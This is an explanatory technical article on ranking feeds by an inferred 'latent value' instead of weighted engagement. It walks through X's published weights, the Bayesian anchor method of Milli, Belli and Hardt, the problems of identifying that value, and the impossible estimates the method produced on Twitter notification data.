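# Ranking by an inferred value: latent-value estimates as recommender objectives, and what happens when the estimate is wrong

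## What is latent value, and why would a recommender aim at it?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as posts, videos, products or phone notifications, to show a person and in what order. Social media companies rely on these systems because their users could never look through everything on offer. The companies usually record what people click, like, reply to, share and watch, train a model to predict those responses, and favour the items likely to produce them. People in the field call the recorded responses engagement.

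Recommenders can easily record engagement, but their logs don't show whether a person was glad to have seen an item. Latent value represents this as an unobserved variable in a statistical model, inferred from people's behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed that recommenders estimate this variable and aim at it directly. They fitted their model to the behaviour of millions of Twitter users.

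### How a feed orders its items

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well documented example of the ordinary method. In August 2026 the company released code that ranks and filters posts in "For You", its default feed. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the release included the parameters that weigh different signals, though X kept some of its moderation systems private.

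The system first cuts millions of candidate posts down to a small set. A model then predicts, for one particular viewer and each remaining post, the probability of a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a block, a report to moderators and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. If $B_k$ is the $k$-th behaviour and $w_k$ its weight, the score of item $i$ for user $u$ is

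$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(B_k = 1 \mid u, i).$$

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, gives the main weights: 0.4 for a click on the post, 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The sum is then adjusted. For example, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep only 75% of their score, and each additional post by the same author counts for less.

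Facebook's feed also draws on many separate predictions. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, these include how likely a user is to skip a video channel and how likely they are to click "Show more".

### How many clicks is a reply worth?

Under X's August weights, a reply counts 12.5 times as much as a click. A hypothetical example shows how much that figure can affect a ranking.

| Behaviour | Weight | Probability for post A | Probability for post B |
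|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Post A scores 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.18, and Post B scores 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.21, so B ranks first. With a reply weight of 2, A would score 0.15 and B 0.12, and the order would reverse. The posts tie at a reply weight of 3.5, where one reply counts as much as just under nine clicks. Even perfectly accurate predictions would not help determine whether the weight should be above or below 3.5.

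The company has changed its weights over time. Social Media Today listed a set from 2023 in which a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. By August 2026 the ratio was 10 to 1, though the prediction models changed in between, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in a later release, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. His figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with engineers repeatedly adjusting the weights.

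Each weight mixes the company's judgement of how much a behaviour matters with a correction for how rare that behaviour is, and an outsider cannot separate the two. After X published the code, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. According to Antipov, the developers added an explanation the next day: the weights multiply probabilities, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. A viewer with a 0.02% chance of reporting a post lowers its score by about 0.047, roughly what a 10% chance of a like adds. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the code, makes the same point about the large positive weights.

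A company can tune its weights by experiment, trying several settings on different groups of users and keeping the best, but it has to choose how to measure "best". If it chooses time spent in the app, it has made time spent the goal, and it still has to justify using that goal to decide what the behaviours are worth. Milli and colleagues add that even correct weights would go out of date. They suggest that the fact that someone had watched a video presumably became less informative once Twitter began to play videos automatically.

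### Behaviour without value

A more basic problem with the weighted sum is that people do all of these things for reasons unrelated to value. They reply because a post made them angry, click because a headline left out the one fact they wanted, and watch videos out of temptation. Even a like is ambiguous, because Twitter users have liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* argues that passive signals, such as pausing on a post while scrolling, have a similar problem because people slow down for trashy content they would never share.

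In August 2026 Nikita Bier, identified as X's former head of product in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger in order to spread. He wrote that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of the same. X responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts, which Bier called a "15x boost". In the code as JOPR describes it, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, so the weight becomes four times as large. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer was unconvinced, and neither of them offered data.

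Whether or not the remedy worked, it makes sense only if a reply to a friend is better evidence of a worthwhile exchange than a reply to a stranger. That is a claim about how behaviour relates to whether an exchange was worthwhile, which the company cares about but does not record. X expressed the claim by adjusting a weight by hand. The alternative is to name the unrecorded variable and model its relation to behaviour explicitly.

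### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. For example, they want to compare people by socio-economic status. It is a construct, a theoretical quantity that one intends to measure. To operationalise a construct is to specify a procedure for measuring it from observations, such as combining a person's income with their education. Each of those observations is a proxy, something recordable that stands in for the construct. The choice of proxies matters because a measure based on income alone, for instance, would leave out wealth and rank a retired landlord with a small pension below a new graduate with a good salary and heavy debts.

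In a statistical model the construct appears as a latent variable, one that never shows up in the data but that the model connects to variables that do. Milli and colleagues treat the value of a recommendation in the same way. Their latent variable $V$ is binary: it equals 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. The objective they propose is

$$P(V = 1 \mid \text{Behaviours}),$$

the probability that the user values the item, given everything the user did with it. This value estimate takes every kind of engagement into account, but only so far as each one is evidence of value. Behaviours come after a recommendation, so a ranker would have to predict the estimate in advance, much as it now predicts clicks.

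The estimate comes from Bayes' rule, which combines two ingredients. One is the prior, the probability that the user values the item before anyone looks at the behaviour. Milli and colleagues set it at 0.5. The other is how often the behaviour occurs when people value an item and how often when they do not. Together they give the posterior, the probability after taking the behaviour into account. For a single behaviour $b$,

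$$P(V=1 \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid V=1)\,P(V=1)}{P(b \mid V=1)\,P(V=1) + P(b \mid V=0)\,P(V=0)}.$$

Suppose users reply to 4% of the items they value and 1% of the items they do not. If the prior probability that a user values an item is 0.5, a reply raises it to 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8. If replies on the platform are instead mostly quarrels, and the two rates are reversed, the same reply lowers the probability to 0.2.

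Inferring value with a model spares the designer from deciding by hand how many clicks equal a reply. The model can also treat a combination of behaviours differently from the sum of its parts, which a fixed list of weights cannot do, and the designer can refit it on new data when users' habits change.

The example also shows why value is hard to infer from logs alone. In both versions, users reply to 2.5% of all items. The company's logs contain that overall rate but not how it splits between valued and unvalued items, so they fit both versions equally well. Yet a reply is evidence that the user values the item in one version and evidence against it in the other. Telling the two apart requires a further assumption. Milli and colleagues use an anchor, a single behaviour whose relation to value they take as known. The designer still has to make judgements, but they now concern the anchor and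 the model's structure instead of dozens of weights, and they determine what "value" means.

### Which value?

$V$ could mean enjoyment in the moment, endorsement on reflection, or long-term benefit, and a ranking built for one will often do badly by another. A person who stays up until two watching videos of pressure washing may enjoy every minute but wish the next morning that the app had stopped at midnight. The same person may neither enjoy a dull explanation of pension rules nor feel glad at the time that they watched it, yet it may turn out to be the most useful thing they saw all year.

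Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, uses psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic responses and slow, deliberate ones to separate behaviour from reflective preference. She argues that fast responses are more frequent and easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour favours them even when they differ from what people want on reflection. She recommends that researchers distinguish behaviour from preference and value, and use surveys to measure reflective preferences. Her argument is theoretical and draws on other people's experiments, and the strength of the effect will vary between platforms.

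A variable attached to one item at a time, like $V$, leaves out how benefit builds up over time unless the designer accounts for it separately. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, by Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), begins with an idealised recommender that equates a user's predicted affinity for an item with the user's utility, the economist's term for how well off something makes a person. It then lists reasons why the two differ. One is that utility builds up over a long relationship with the system, through discovery, changing circumstances and what the person has already seen. For example, a tenth good video on the same subject may add nothing.

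Researchers who compare a feed with people's values also have to choose what they mean by "values". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which a Stanford-led team gave 715 X users a questionnaire based on 19 basic human values and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Posts that conflicted with a user's own values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. This is good evidence that engagement ranking departs from the principles people profess. But a post can conflict with a user's principles and still be worth their time, since someone who prizes kindness may want to read about an act of cruelty. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* instead compared Twitter's ranking with users' stated preferences.

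Data cannot determine which of these meanings a recommender should use. Surveys can show what people endorse, and experiments can show which feed keeps them coming back, but neither can establish that endorsement matters more than enjoyment, or that coming back is good. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this is a normative decision, and they consider it a merit of their framework that designers have to face it. Designers who use a weighted sum also make this decision, but they can do so without stating it.

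### When a measure becomes a target

Once a designer has picked a meaning of value and built an estimate of it, they will want to rank by the estimate, which makes it a target. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to reflect what it is meant to measure less well once people use it as a target. A school's exam results may be a fair guide to its teaching until its funding depends on them and teachers begin to drill for the exam. Similarly, replies may be a fair sign of good conversations until a recommender ranks by them. Once the system promotes whatever draws replies, it will also promote posts that draw them for other reasons, and some authors will learn to write such posts.

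Latent value is a better idea than clicks, but the law still applies because the system ranks by an estimate of it. The estimate can also be wrong from the start. If the designer assumes the 4% and 1% from the earlier example when the true figures are the other way round, the model will still produce a probability for every item, and the company will still call it value, but it will be highest for posts that start quarrels. An estimate that is called value but tracks something else because an assumption behind it is false is a misidentified proxy.

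## How can a value nobody observes be inferred from behaviour?

As the earlier reply example showed, the same logs can fit two opposite accounts of what a behaviour means. Recording a second behaviour does not settle which account is right. The value is identified only if the data and the stated assumptions together allow a single answer for it. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) assume that the distribution of the observed variables is known exactly, and ask whether it determines the hidden part of the model. If it does not, a larger sample will not help.

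### Three models that fit the same logs

Suppose 6% of items on a platform receive a like, 2.5% a reply and 0.21% both. A designer assumes that users value half of all items, and that likes and replies occur independently among the valued items and among the unvalued ones. All three models below reproduce the logged figures exactly.

| Model | Like rate, valued / unvalued items | Reply rate, valued / unvalued items | Value estimate after a like | Value estimate after a reply |
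|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 2% | 4% / 1% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8.4% / 3.6% | 5% / 0% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2% / 10% | 1% / 4% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A like is slightly better evidence of value than a reply in model 1, but much worse evidence in model 2. The two models would produce different rankings, and nobody could ever tell from these logs which model was right.

Model 3 is model 1 with the valued and unvalued items exchanged. Statisticians call this label swapping, and every model with hidden classes allows it. It rarely matters to a biologist who sorts bacteria into groups and can name the groups afterwards. But a recommender with the labels swapped would promote the items its users valued least.

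Models 1 and 2 differ in more than their labels. A model of this kind has five unknowns (the share of valued items and two rates for each behaviour), but the logs contain only three independent frequencies. Fixing the share at a half still leaves four unknowns. J. Kruskal, whose work Allman and colleagues build on, pointed out that a table of two behaviours never has a unique decomposition into hidden classes. Without the independence assumption, the designer could even define $V$ as a coin toss unrelated to behaviour, or as a copy of the click, and either would fit the logs perfectly.

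### What an anchor has to be like

Milli and colleagues narrow the choice by placing an anchor in a Bayesian network, a diagram with one node per variable in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its children are the nodes it points to. For example, if people have to click on a post before they can reply, the click is a parent of the reply. The missing arrows imply that, once one knows the values of a variable's parents, the other variables that do not descend from it carry no further information about it.

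The first assumption about the anchor $A$ is that it carries information about value. For every combination $b$ of the other behaviours, the probability of the anchor must differ between valued and unvalued items. A report button that people pressed equally often on both would be useless as an anchor. A button that appears only after someone opens a post would also fail, because its rate on unopened posts is zero whatever their value.

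The second assumption is that the anchor has no children, meaning that no other behaviour depends on it. Milli and colleagues reason that strong explicit feedback usually comes last, as when someone reports a post and it disappears from their timeline. But the disappearance could also break the assumption, because some people might have gone on to reply if the post had stayed. Replies and reports would then rarely occur together, partly because people can't reply to a post that has disappeared, and the model would overrate replies as evidence of value.

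The third assumption concerns the anchor's parents other than $V$. Writing $w$ for their values, Milli and colleagues require that

$$P(V=1 \mid A=1, w) = P(V=1 \mid A=1).$$

A report must be equally informative whether or not the person clicked on the post first. The argument for this is that people give such strong feedback only when they are confident. The requirement applies only when someone reports a post. The absence of a report may well mean different things for someone who read the post and someone who scrolled past it.

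The graph also assumes that nothing outside it causes the anchor. Some outside causes are harmless, such as a slip of the thumb that affects nothing else, but causes that the anchor shares with another behaviour can distort the estimate. Suppose some people use the menus on posts far more than others, so they report more posts and copy more links. If the graph has no node for this habit, the extra reports that accompany copied links will look like a sign of low value.

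### From anchor rates to value

Take one combination $b$ of the other behaviours, such as a click and a reply and nothing else. The logs record how often $b$ occurs with the anchor and without it, whereas the designer wants to know how often it occurs with value and without it. Let $a_1 = P(A=1 \mid b, V=1)$ be the anchor's rate among valued items with that combination, and $a_0 = P(A=1 \mid b, V=0)$ its rate among unvalued ones. Then

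$$\begin{pmatrix} P(b, A=0) \\ P(b, A=1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-a_0 & 1-a_1 \\ a_0 & a_1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} P(b, V=0) \\ P(b, V=1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the designer knows $a_0$ and $a_1$, these are two equations with two unknowns. The first assumption guarantees that the matrix has a nonzero determinant, $a_1 - a_0$, so inverting it solves the equations. Theorem 1 in Milli and colleagues shows more generally that, under the same assumption, the distribution of all the recorded behaviours, together with the anchor's rates $P(A \mid V, B)$, uniquely determines $P(V \mid A, B)$.

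Solving for $P(b, V=1)$ and dividing by $P(b)$ gives a formula that is easier to read:

$$P(V=1 \mid b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid b) - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

The value estimate is how far the logged anchor rate is along the way from the rate for unvalued items to the rate for valued ones. Suppose people press a "useful" button on 1% of unvalued items and 11% of valued items. If they press it on 6% of the items with combination $b$, which is halfway between the two rates, half of those items are valued. Bayes' rule then updates this estimate based on whether a particular user pressed the button.

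Dividing by $a_1 - a_0$ makes the estimate sensitive to noise when the two rates are close together, as they are for rare feedback. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, uses the same inversion and warns that sampling variability increases substantially with measurement error. Suppose people press a button on 2% of unvalued items and never on valued ones. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the logged rate then changes the value estimate by 0.05. If the true rate after a reply is 0.4%, measuring it that closely takes about 16,000 replies.

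### What the designer has to supply

Theorem 1 requires the anchor's rates for every combination of behaviours, and a dozen yes-or-no behaviours have 4,096 combinations. Under the second assumption, the anchor has no children and so depends only on $V$ and $w$. The designer then needs its rates only for the combinations of its parents (Corollary 1).

Those rates still involve $V$, which nobody has observed. Corollary 2 uses the third assumption to obtain them from quantities the designer might be able to supply. The first step gives the share of all items that have parent values $w$, receive the anchor and are valued:

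$$P(w, A=1, V=1) = P(w, A=1)\,P(V=1 \mid A=1).$$

Subtracting $P(w, A=1, V=1)$ from $P(w, A=1)$ gives the share of items that have the anchor but that users do not value, and subtracting it from $P(w, V=1)$ gives the share that users value but that lack the anchor. The share with neither also follows by subtraction, and the anchor's rates are ratios of these shares.

The frequencies of the recorded behaviours come from the logs, but the designer has to supply three more inputs: $P(V)$, $P(V=1 \mid A=1)$ and $P(w \mid V)$. $P(V)$ is the prior share of valued items. Milli and colleagues say it does not matter much because it only rescales the estimates. They set $P(V=1 \mid A=1)$ close to 0 for an anchor that expresses strong dislike and close to 1 for one that expresses strong approval.

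Pearl gives a reason for caution about the second input. He prefers to specify the probability of a proxy given the hidden variable, because he considers it more reliable and more likely to carry over to new settings than the probability of the hidden variable given the proxy. Suppose people report 2% of the items they don't value and 0.1% of those they do. If they value half of what they see, about 5% of reported items are valued. If the recommender improves until they value 90%, that figure rises to 31%, although nobody has changed how they use the report button. An anchor that valued items never receive avoids this problem, because the probability that an item with the anchor is valued stays at zero.

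The third input, $P(w \mid V)$, is the hardest to obtain. Milli and colleagues estimate it from two sets of past recommendations, one sent at random and one chosen by an algorithm, which many companies already have from their experiments. They assume that the share of valued items differs between the sets, but that people respond to valued items in the same way in both, and likewise to unvalued ones. If $R$ marks the random set and $C$ the chosen one,

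$$P_R(w) = P(w \mid V=1)\,P_R(V=1) + P(w \mid V=0)\,P_R(V=0),$$

$$P_C(w) = P(w \mid V=1)\,P_C(V=1) + P(w \mid V=0)\,P_C(V=0).$$

The designer guesses the share of valued items in each set, measures the left-hand sides and solves for the two unknowns.

A made-up example shows how much the estimated click rates depend on the designer's guesses. Suppose the click is the anchor's only other parent, and people click on 5% of the random items and 11% of the chosen ones. If the designer guesses that users value 20% of the random items and 50% of the chosen ones, the equations give click rates of 21% for valued items and 1% for unvalued ones. If the first guess is 10% and the second stays at 50%, the rates become 18.5% and 3.5%. If the first guess is 30%, the click rate for unvalued items is −4%, which is impossible.

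These guesses alone determine what a click implies about value. By Bayes' rule, with a prior of 0.5 and clicks on 11% of items, the value estimate after a click is 0.21 × 0.5 / 0.11 = 0.95 under the first guess and 0.84 under the second. The calculation does not use the anchor. The anchor can help distinguish replies from likes among posts that people clicked on, but it provides no information about how its own parents occur together. Milli and colleagues call the two-dataset method a heuristic that needs care. They warn that if the algorithm has been optimising for clicks, its users may click more for reasons other than value.

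Milli and colleagues estimate the rest of the network one node at a time. They estimate behaviours without an arrow from $V$ directly from the logs. For each of the others, they repeat the matrix inversion, taking parents before children so that each step can use earlier results.

### When valued items never receive the anchor

The method becomes simpler if the anchor expresses dislike and people never use it on items they value. Milli and colleagues do not write out the resulting formula, but it follows from their equations. Let $b$ again be a full combination of the other behaviours, which includes the parent values $w$. Because the anchor has no children, its overall rate given $b$ is

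$$P(A=1 \mid b) = P(V=1 \mid b)\,P(A=1 \mid w, V=1) + P(V=0 \mid b)\,P(A=1 \mid w, V=0).$$

The first term is zero, since valued items never receive the anchor. Replacing $P(V=0 \mid b)$ with $1 - P(V=1 \mid b)$ and rearranging gives

$$P(V=1 \mid b) = 1 - \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{P(A=1 \mid w, V=0)}.$$

The third assumption then follows automatically, because if no anchored item is valued, none is valued whether or not the user clicked it. The inference therefore depends entirely on anchored items never being valued, the structure of the graph, and the guesses about $P(w \mid V)$.

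If the anchor has no parents besides $V$, the denominator is its rate on all unvalued items, and the formula also works for one behaviour at a time. Suppose users value half of all items and press the anchor on 1% of everything they see. All of those presses fall on the unvalued half, so users press the anchor on 2% of unvalued items. The table applies the formula to three behaviours, first with this prior of 0.5 and then with a prior of 0.8, which raises the rate on unvalued items to 5%.

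| Behaviour | Anchor rate after it | Value estimate, prior 0.5 | Value estimate, prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.4% | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Click | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Opt-out | 5% | −1.5 | 0 |

A probability of −1.5 is impossible. Even if users valued none of the items after which they opted out, the anchor rate should be 2%, but it is 5%. Unless this is small-sample noise, at least one assumption must be false. Pearl likewise interprets such results as showing that the data and the postulated error rates are incompatible with the graph.

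A designer can't tell from the impossible number alone which assumption failed. The prior may be too low, since a prior of 0.8 is just high enough to bring the opt-out estimate up to zero. Or opt-outs and the anchor may share a cause that is missing from the graph, such as a bad mood that leads a user to press every button that promises fewer notifications. The two explanations call for different repairs, because raising the prior would remove the impossible number without adding the missing cause to the graph.

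The assumptions can be wrong even when the estimate is a possible number. The estimate of 0.4 after a click looks reasonable and would make clicks mild evidence against value. But people often need to open something before they can tell that they dislike it. If so, the click should be a parent of the anchor, and the earlier guesses about random and chosen items would put the estimate at 0.84 or 0.95, with the same 1.2% in the logs.

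A small error in the anchor does less harm in this example. If 10% of the anchored items are in fact valued, the general formula gives 0.875 after a reply and 0.375 after a click, so a reply still ranks above a click.

The table also shows that the hidden variable adds little when the anchor has no other parents. Estimated value falls linearly as the anchor rate rises, so ranking behaviours by estimated value is the same as ranking them by how rarely the anchor accompanies them. The prior changes the estimates but not their order, which a company could get directly from the logs without the hidden variable. The model can change the order only when the anchor has other parents to correct for, and that correction relies on the designer's guesses about those parents.

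### Other routes to the hidden variable

Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same formula to learn from positive and unlabelled data, where some examples are confirmed positives and the rest have no label. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. They had a list of proteins already in the database, but no list of proteins that did not belong. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that an unlabelled example may be negative, or it may be a positive that nobody labelled. A recommender with a negative anchor has the same problem. Pressing the anchor labels an item as unvalued, but a user who doesn't press it may have valued the item or may not have bothered to press.

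Elkan and Noto prove that if every positive example has the same chance $c$ of being labelled, the probability of being positive equals the probability of being labelled divided by $c$. If "positive" means unvalued and "labelled" means anchored, this is the simple form in which the anchor has no parent other than value. They also note that the predicted label probability can never exceed $c$, which is the limit that the opt-outs broke.

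Their method needs no guessed prior because it estimates $c$ from the data. In a simulation with 500 positive examples, a fifth of them labelled, they estimated $c$ at 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2. One of their estimators is the highest label probability among the examples. In the anchor example, it would set $c$ at the 5% seen after opt-outs, and 20% of items would be counted as unvalued, which is the prior of 0.8 from the table. But this replaces the guess with the assumption that users value nothing they opt out after.

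Assuming equal chances of a label is often unrealistic. Bekker and Davis give the example of a sponsored link, where the chance of a click depends on the link's position on the page as well as on the person's interest. In a second paper, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), they let the chance depend on some of an example's attributes, much as Milli and colleagues let the anchor's rate depend on its other parents. This has a similar drawback, because if nobody knows how the labels arise, the researcher needs further assumptions to learn it. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for biased labels have to estimate each example's chance of a label or make restrictive assumptions about it.

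Medical researchers have used anchors to infer diseases from patient records. Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2015), in *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis*, require each hidden disease to have an anchor whose only parent is that disease. In return, they can handle many hidden variables at once and learn how these depend on one another. Of the precedents Milli and colleagues name, the closest is *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models* (2016), by the same three researchers. There, too, the anchor depends only on the true condition, and its error rates must be known in advance. Milli and colleagues allow the anchor to have other parents, which is why they need the third assumption and the extra input $P(w \mid V)$.

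Halpern and colleagues also discuss how to estimate the error rates rather than guess them. One way is to use two anchors for the same hidden variable and a third observation correlated with them. Another is to collect a few direct labels. In their medical study, a physician answered a small number of questions about each patient during ordinary work, and a limited number of such answers is enough to estimate an anchor's error rates accurately. A company that runs a recommender could ask a sample of users whether they valued particular items, then compare the answers with their use of the anchor. This seems the most attractive option for a company, since it replaces a guess about value with evidence. But the result depends on how well the survey question captures the intended meaning of value, and people who answer surveys may not use the anchor as others do.

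Causal inference researchers also use the matrix inversion, to estimate the effect of one variable on another when a hidden third variable influences both and they have only a noisy proxy for it. Pearl shows that if the proxy depends only on the hidden variable and its error rates are known, one can reconstruct the joint distribution of all three variables and remove the bias. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derive new conditions under which proxies suffice, with or without an outside study. They are estimating the causal effect, so they don't need to say exactly what the hidden variable is, but anyone building a recommender that ranks by that variable does.

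Inference is possible even without an anchor or known error rates. Allman and colleagues use Kruskal's theorem to show that three yes-or-no signals are generally enough to identify two hidden classes, provided the signals are independent within each class. Three signals give seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: one class share and six rates. There are exceptions, such as when a signal is equally common in both classes, but they make up a vanishingly small part of the possible models.

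The independence condition is a serious obstacle for a feed, because only people who click can reply, and people who reply tend to linger. When Milli and colleagues treated all of Twitter's behaviours as independent given value, most of their estimates came out negative.

The three-signal method also does not show what the classes represent. Even if the independence condition held, the most likely split in many logs would be between people who press buttons often and people who rarely do, because that difference affects every behaviour. Other identification results have a similar gap. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proves that its recommender can recover each hidden component of a user's preferences up to an invertible transformation, which may stretch the component's scale or reverse its direction. An anchor is meant to supply the missing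 meaning and direction. A "not interested" button can do so only if people press it because they do not value the item.

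## What did Twitter's value estimate measure?

Milli and colleagues tried their method on Twitter's push notifications and published enough numbers to work out what the estimate tracked. For clicks and opens, it tracked how much better than chance Twitter's existing algorithm was at getting them. For behaviours that follow a click or open, such as replies, it also depended on how rarely people combined them with a request to see fewer such notifications.

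### The notifications and the anchor

A machine-learning system chose the notifications in the study, such as alerts that several people had just liked a tweet or that someone had tweeted after a long silence. Users typically received less than one of these a day. Milli and colleagues fitted their model to every interaction that millions of users had with these notifications over three days. Milli did the work as an intern at Twitter, Belli worked there, and Hardt was a paid consultant to the company.

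Users could reach the tweet by opening the notification from the home screen or by clicking on it in the notifications tab inside the app. They could then favourite the tweet (Twitter's term for a like), retweet it, quote it with a comment, reply, follow a link or watch a video. Twitter also recorded whether they stayed on the tweet for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds, and whether they went on to spend a long time in the app. Users could opt out of home-screen notifications at any point. Twitter attributed an opt-out to every selected notification the user had seen within a day of opting out, usually one or two.

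The anchor was a "See less often" button that users could press on a notification in the tab. Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. This is plausible for a button that few people bother with, but the label is about future notifications. A football fan might be glad to learn that her club had signed a striker and still press the button because she doesn't want her phone to buzz about football at work. The anchor would then reflect an unwelcome interruption, even though she was glad to get the news. For a system that decides when to interrupt people, knowing this may be more useful than knowing whether she valued the tweet.

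In the Bayesian network, value has an arrow to every behaviour except seeing the notification in the tab. Milli and colleagues treat seeing it there as a random event, because people visit the tab to check many other notifications. Clicks and opens have arrows to everything a user can do after reaching the tweet. In the final version of the network, the anchor has three parents besides value: seeing the notification in the tab, clicking on it and opening it.

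The button appears only in the notifications tab, so someone who deals with a notification on the home screen and never sees it in the tab can't press the button. For those notifications, the anchor carries no information about value, which violates the method's first assumption. Milli and colleagues don't discuss this problem or explain how they fitted this part of the model.

### Three versions of the model

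Milli and colleagues compared three networks. Naive Bayes, the simplest, assumes that all behaviours are independent of each other given whether the user valued the notification. The second network adds an arrow between two behaviours when one requires the other. For example, a reply requires a click or an open. The full model also adds arrows from click and open to the anchor.

The table shows the value estimate after each of ten behaviours. Some of the raw estimates are negative, though a probability cannot be. For their main results, Milli and colleagues clamped every estimate to the range from 0 to 1, so negative values became 0. The clamped figures are in brackets where they differ.

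| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Without arrows from click and open to the anchor | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | −99.74 (0) | −0.932 (0) | −0.072 (0) |
| Click | −1.194 (0) | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open | −0.366 (0) | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Long session afterwards | −1.092 (0) | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watched the video | −0.475 (0) | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
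| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quote tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The prior is 0.5, so a behaviour with a figure below 0.5 is evidence against value. In the second network, this is true of eight of the twelve behaviours other than opt-out, including clicking, opening and watching the video. In the full model, all twelve are evidence for value.

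All three networks used the same logs and the same anchor, and differed only in their arrows. Depending on the arrows, lingering for more than 20 seconds was either fairly strong evidence that a user did not value a notification or nearly conclusive evidence that they did.

### Why opt-outs scored −99.74

The naive Bayes column has a simple interpretation. The paper doesn't state it, but it follows from the published equations. Because the anchor has no parent besides value in this network, the simple form of the anchor formula applies, and a prior of 0.5 makes the anchor's rate on unvalued notifications twice its overall rate. If $L$ is the anchor's rate after a behaviour $b$ divided by its overall rate, then

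$$P(V=1 \mid b) = 1 - \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{2\,P(A=1)} = 1 - \frac{L}{2}.$$

Statisticians call $L$ the lift. The estimate for clicks, −1.194, implies a lift of about 4.4, which means people pressed "See less often" about 4.4 times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general. The lift is 2.7 for opens, 0.84 for favourites and about 201 for opt-outs.

Low value alone could explain a lift of at most 2, but the lift for opt-outs is about a hundred times that. Something else must link opt-outs to the anchor. It could be irritation with notifications in general, or attention, since people who never notice a notification produce neither signal.

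The lift of 201 also means that the anchor's overall rate was at most 0.5%. It would have been that high only if everyone who opted out had pressed the button.

Epidemiologists get similarly impossible numbers when they correct disease rates for imperfect tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues review a 1978 formula for this correction in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026). It is the same as the anchor formula, with a test result in place of the anchor and disease in place of value. Like Pearl, they interpret an answer below 0 or above 1 as a sign that the assumptions conflict with the data. They advise researchers who try a range of error rates to discard any rates that produce such an answer.

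A small sample can also push an estimate slightly below zero. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study tested positive for HIV, on a test that gave a false positive for about 3% of people without the virus. The corrected rate was 2.4%. If only 6 had tested positive, the same formula would have given about −0.5%, which would be little cause for concern. The full model's −0.072 for opt-outs might be noise of this kind, or the model might still be missing some of the shared causes. Readers can't tell which, because the Twitter paper gives no margins of error.

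Clamping makes the problem harder to see. In the clamped results, opt-outs score 0 in all three models, although the first was wildly inconsistent with the logs and the third only slightly. Halpern, Horng and Sontag also clip some of their estimates in *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models*, arguing that with enough data from the model, the estimates would fall in the valid range without clipping. That justifies clipping when samples are small. With data from millions of users, a large negative estimate is much more likely to mean that the data did not come from the model. For another part of their method, Halpern and colleagues search for the valid probabilities that best fit the data, which avoids impossible values but can't correct a false assumption either.

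Impossible estimates are still useful for testing the graph, because a designer has few other ways to do it. If two behaviours are connected only through value, they should be independent among valued notifications and among unvalued ones, but nobody knows which notifications are which. Pearl points out that researchers cannot test such independence directly when they have only a noisy proxy for the variable. He suggests substitute tests for linear models, but these require knowing about the proxy's errors.

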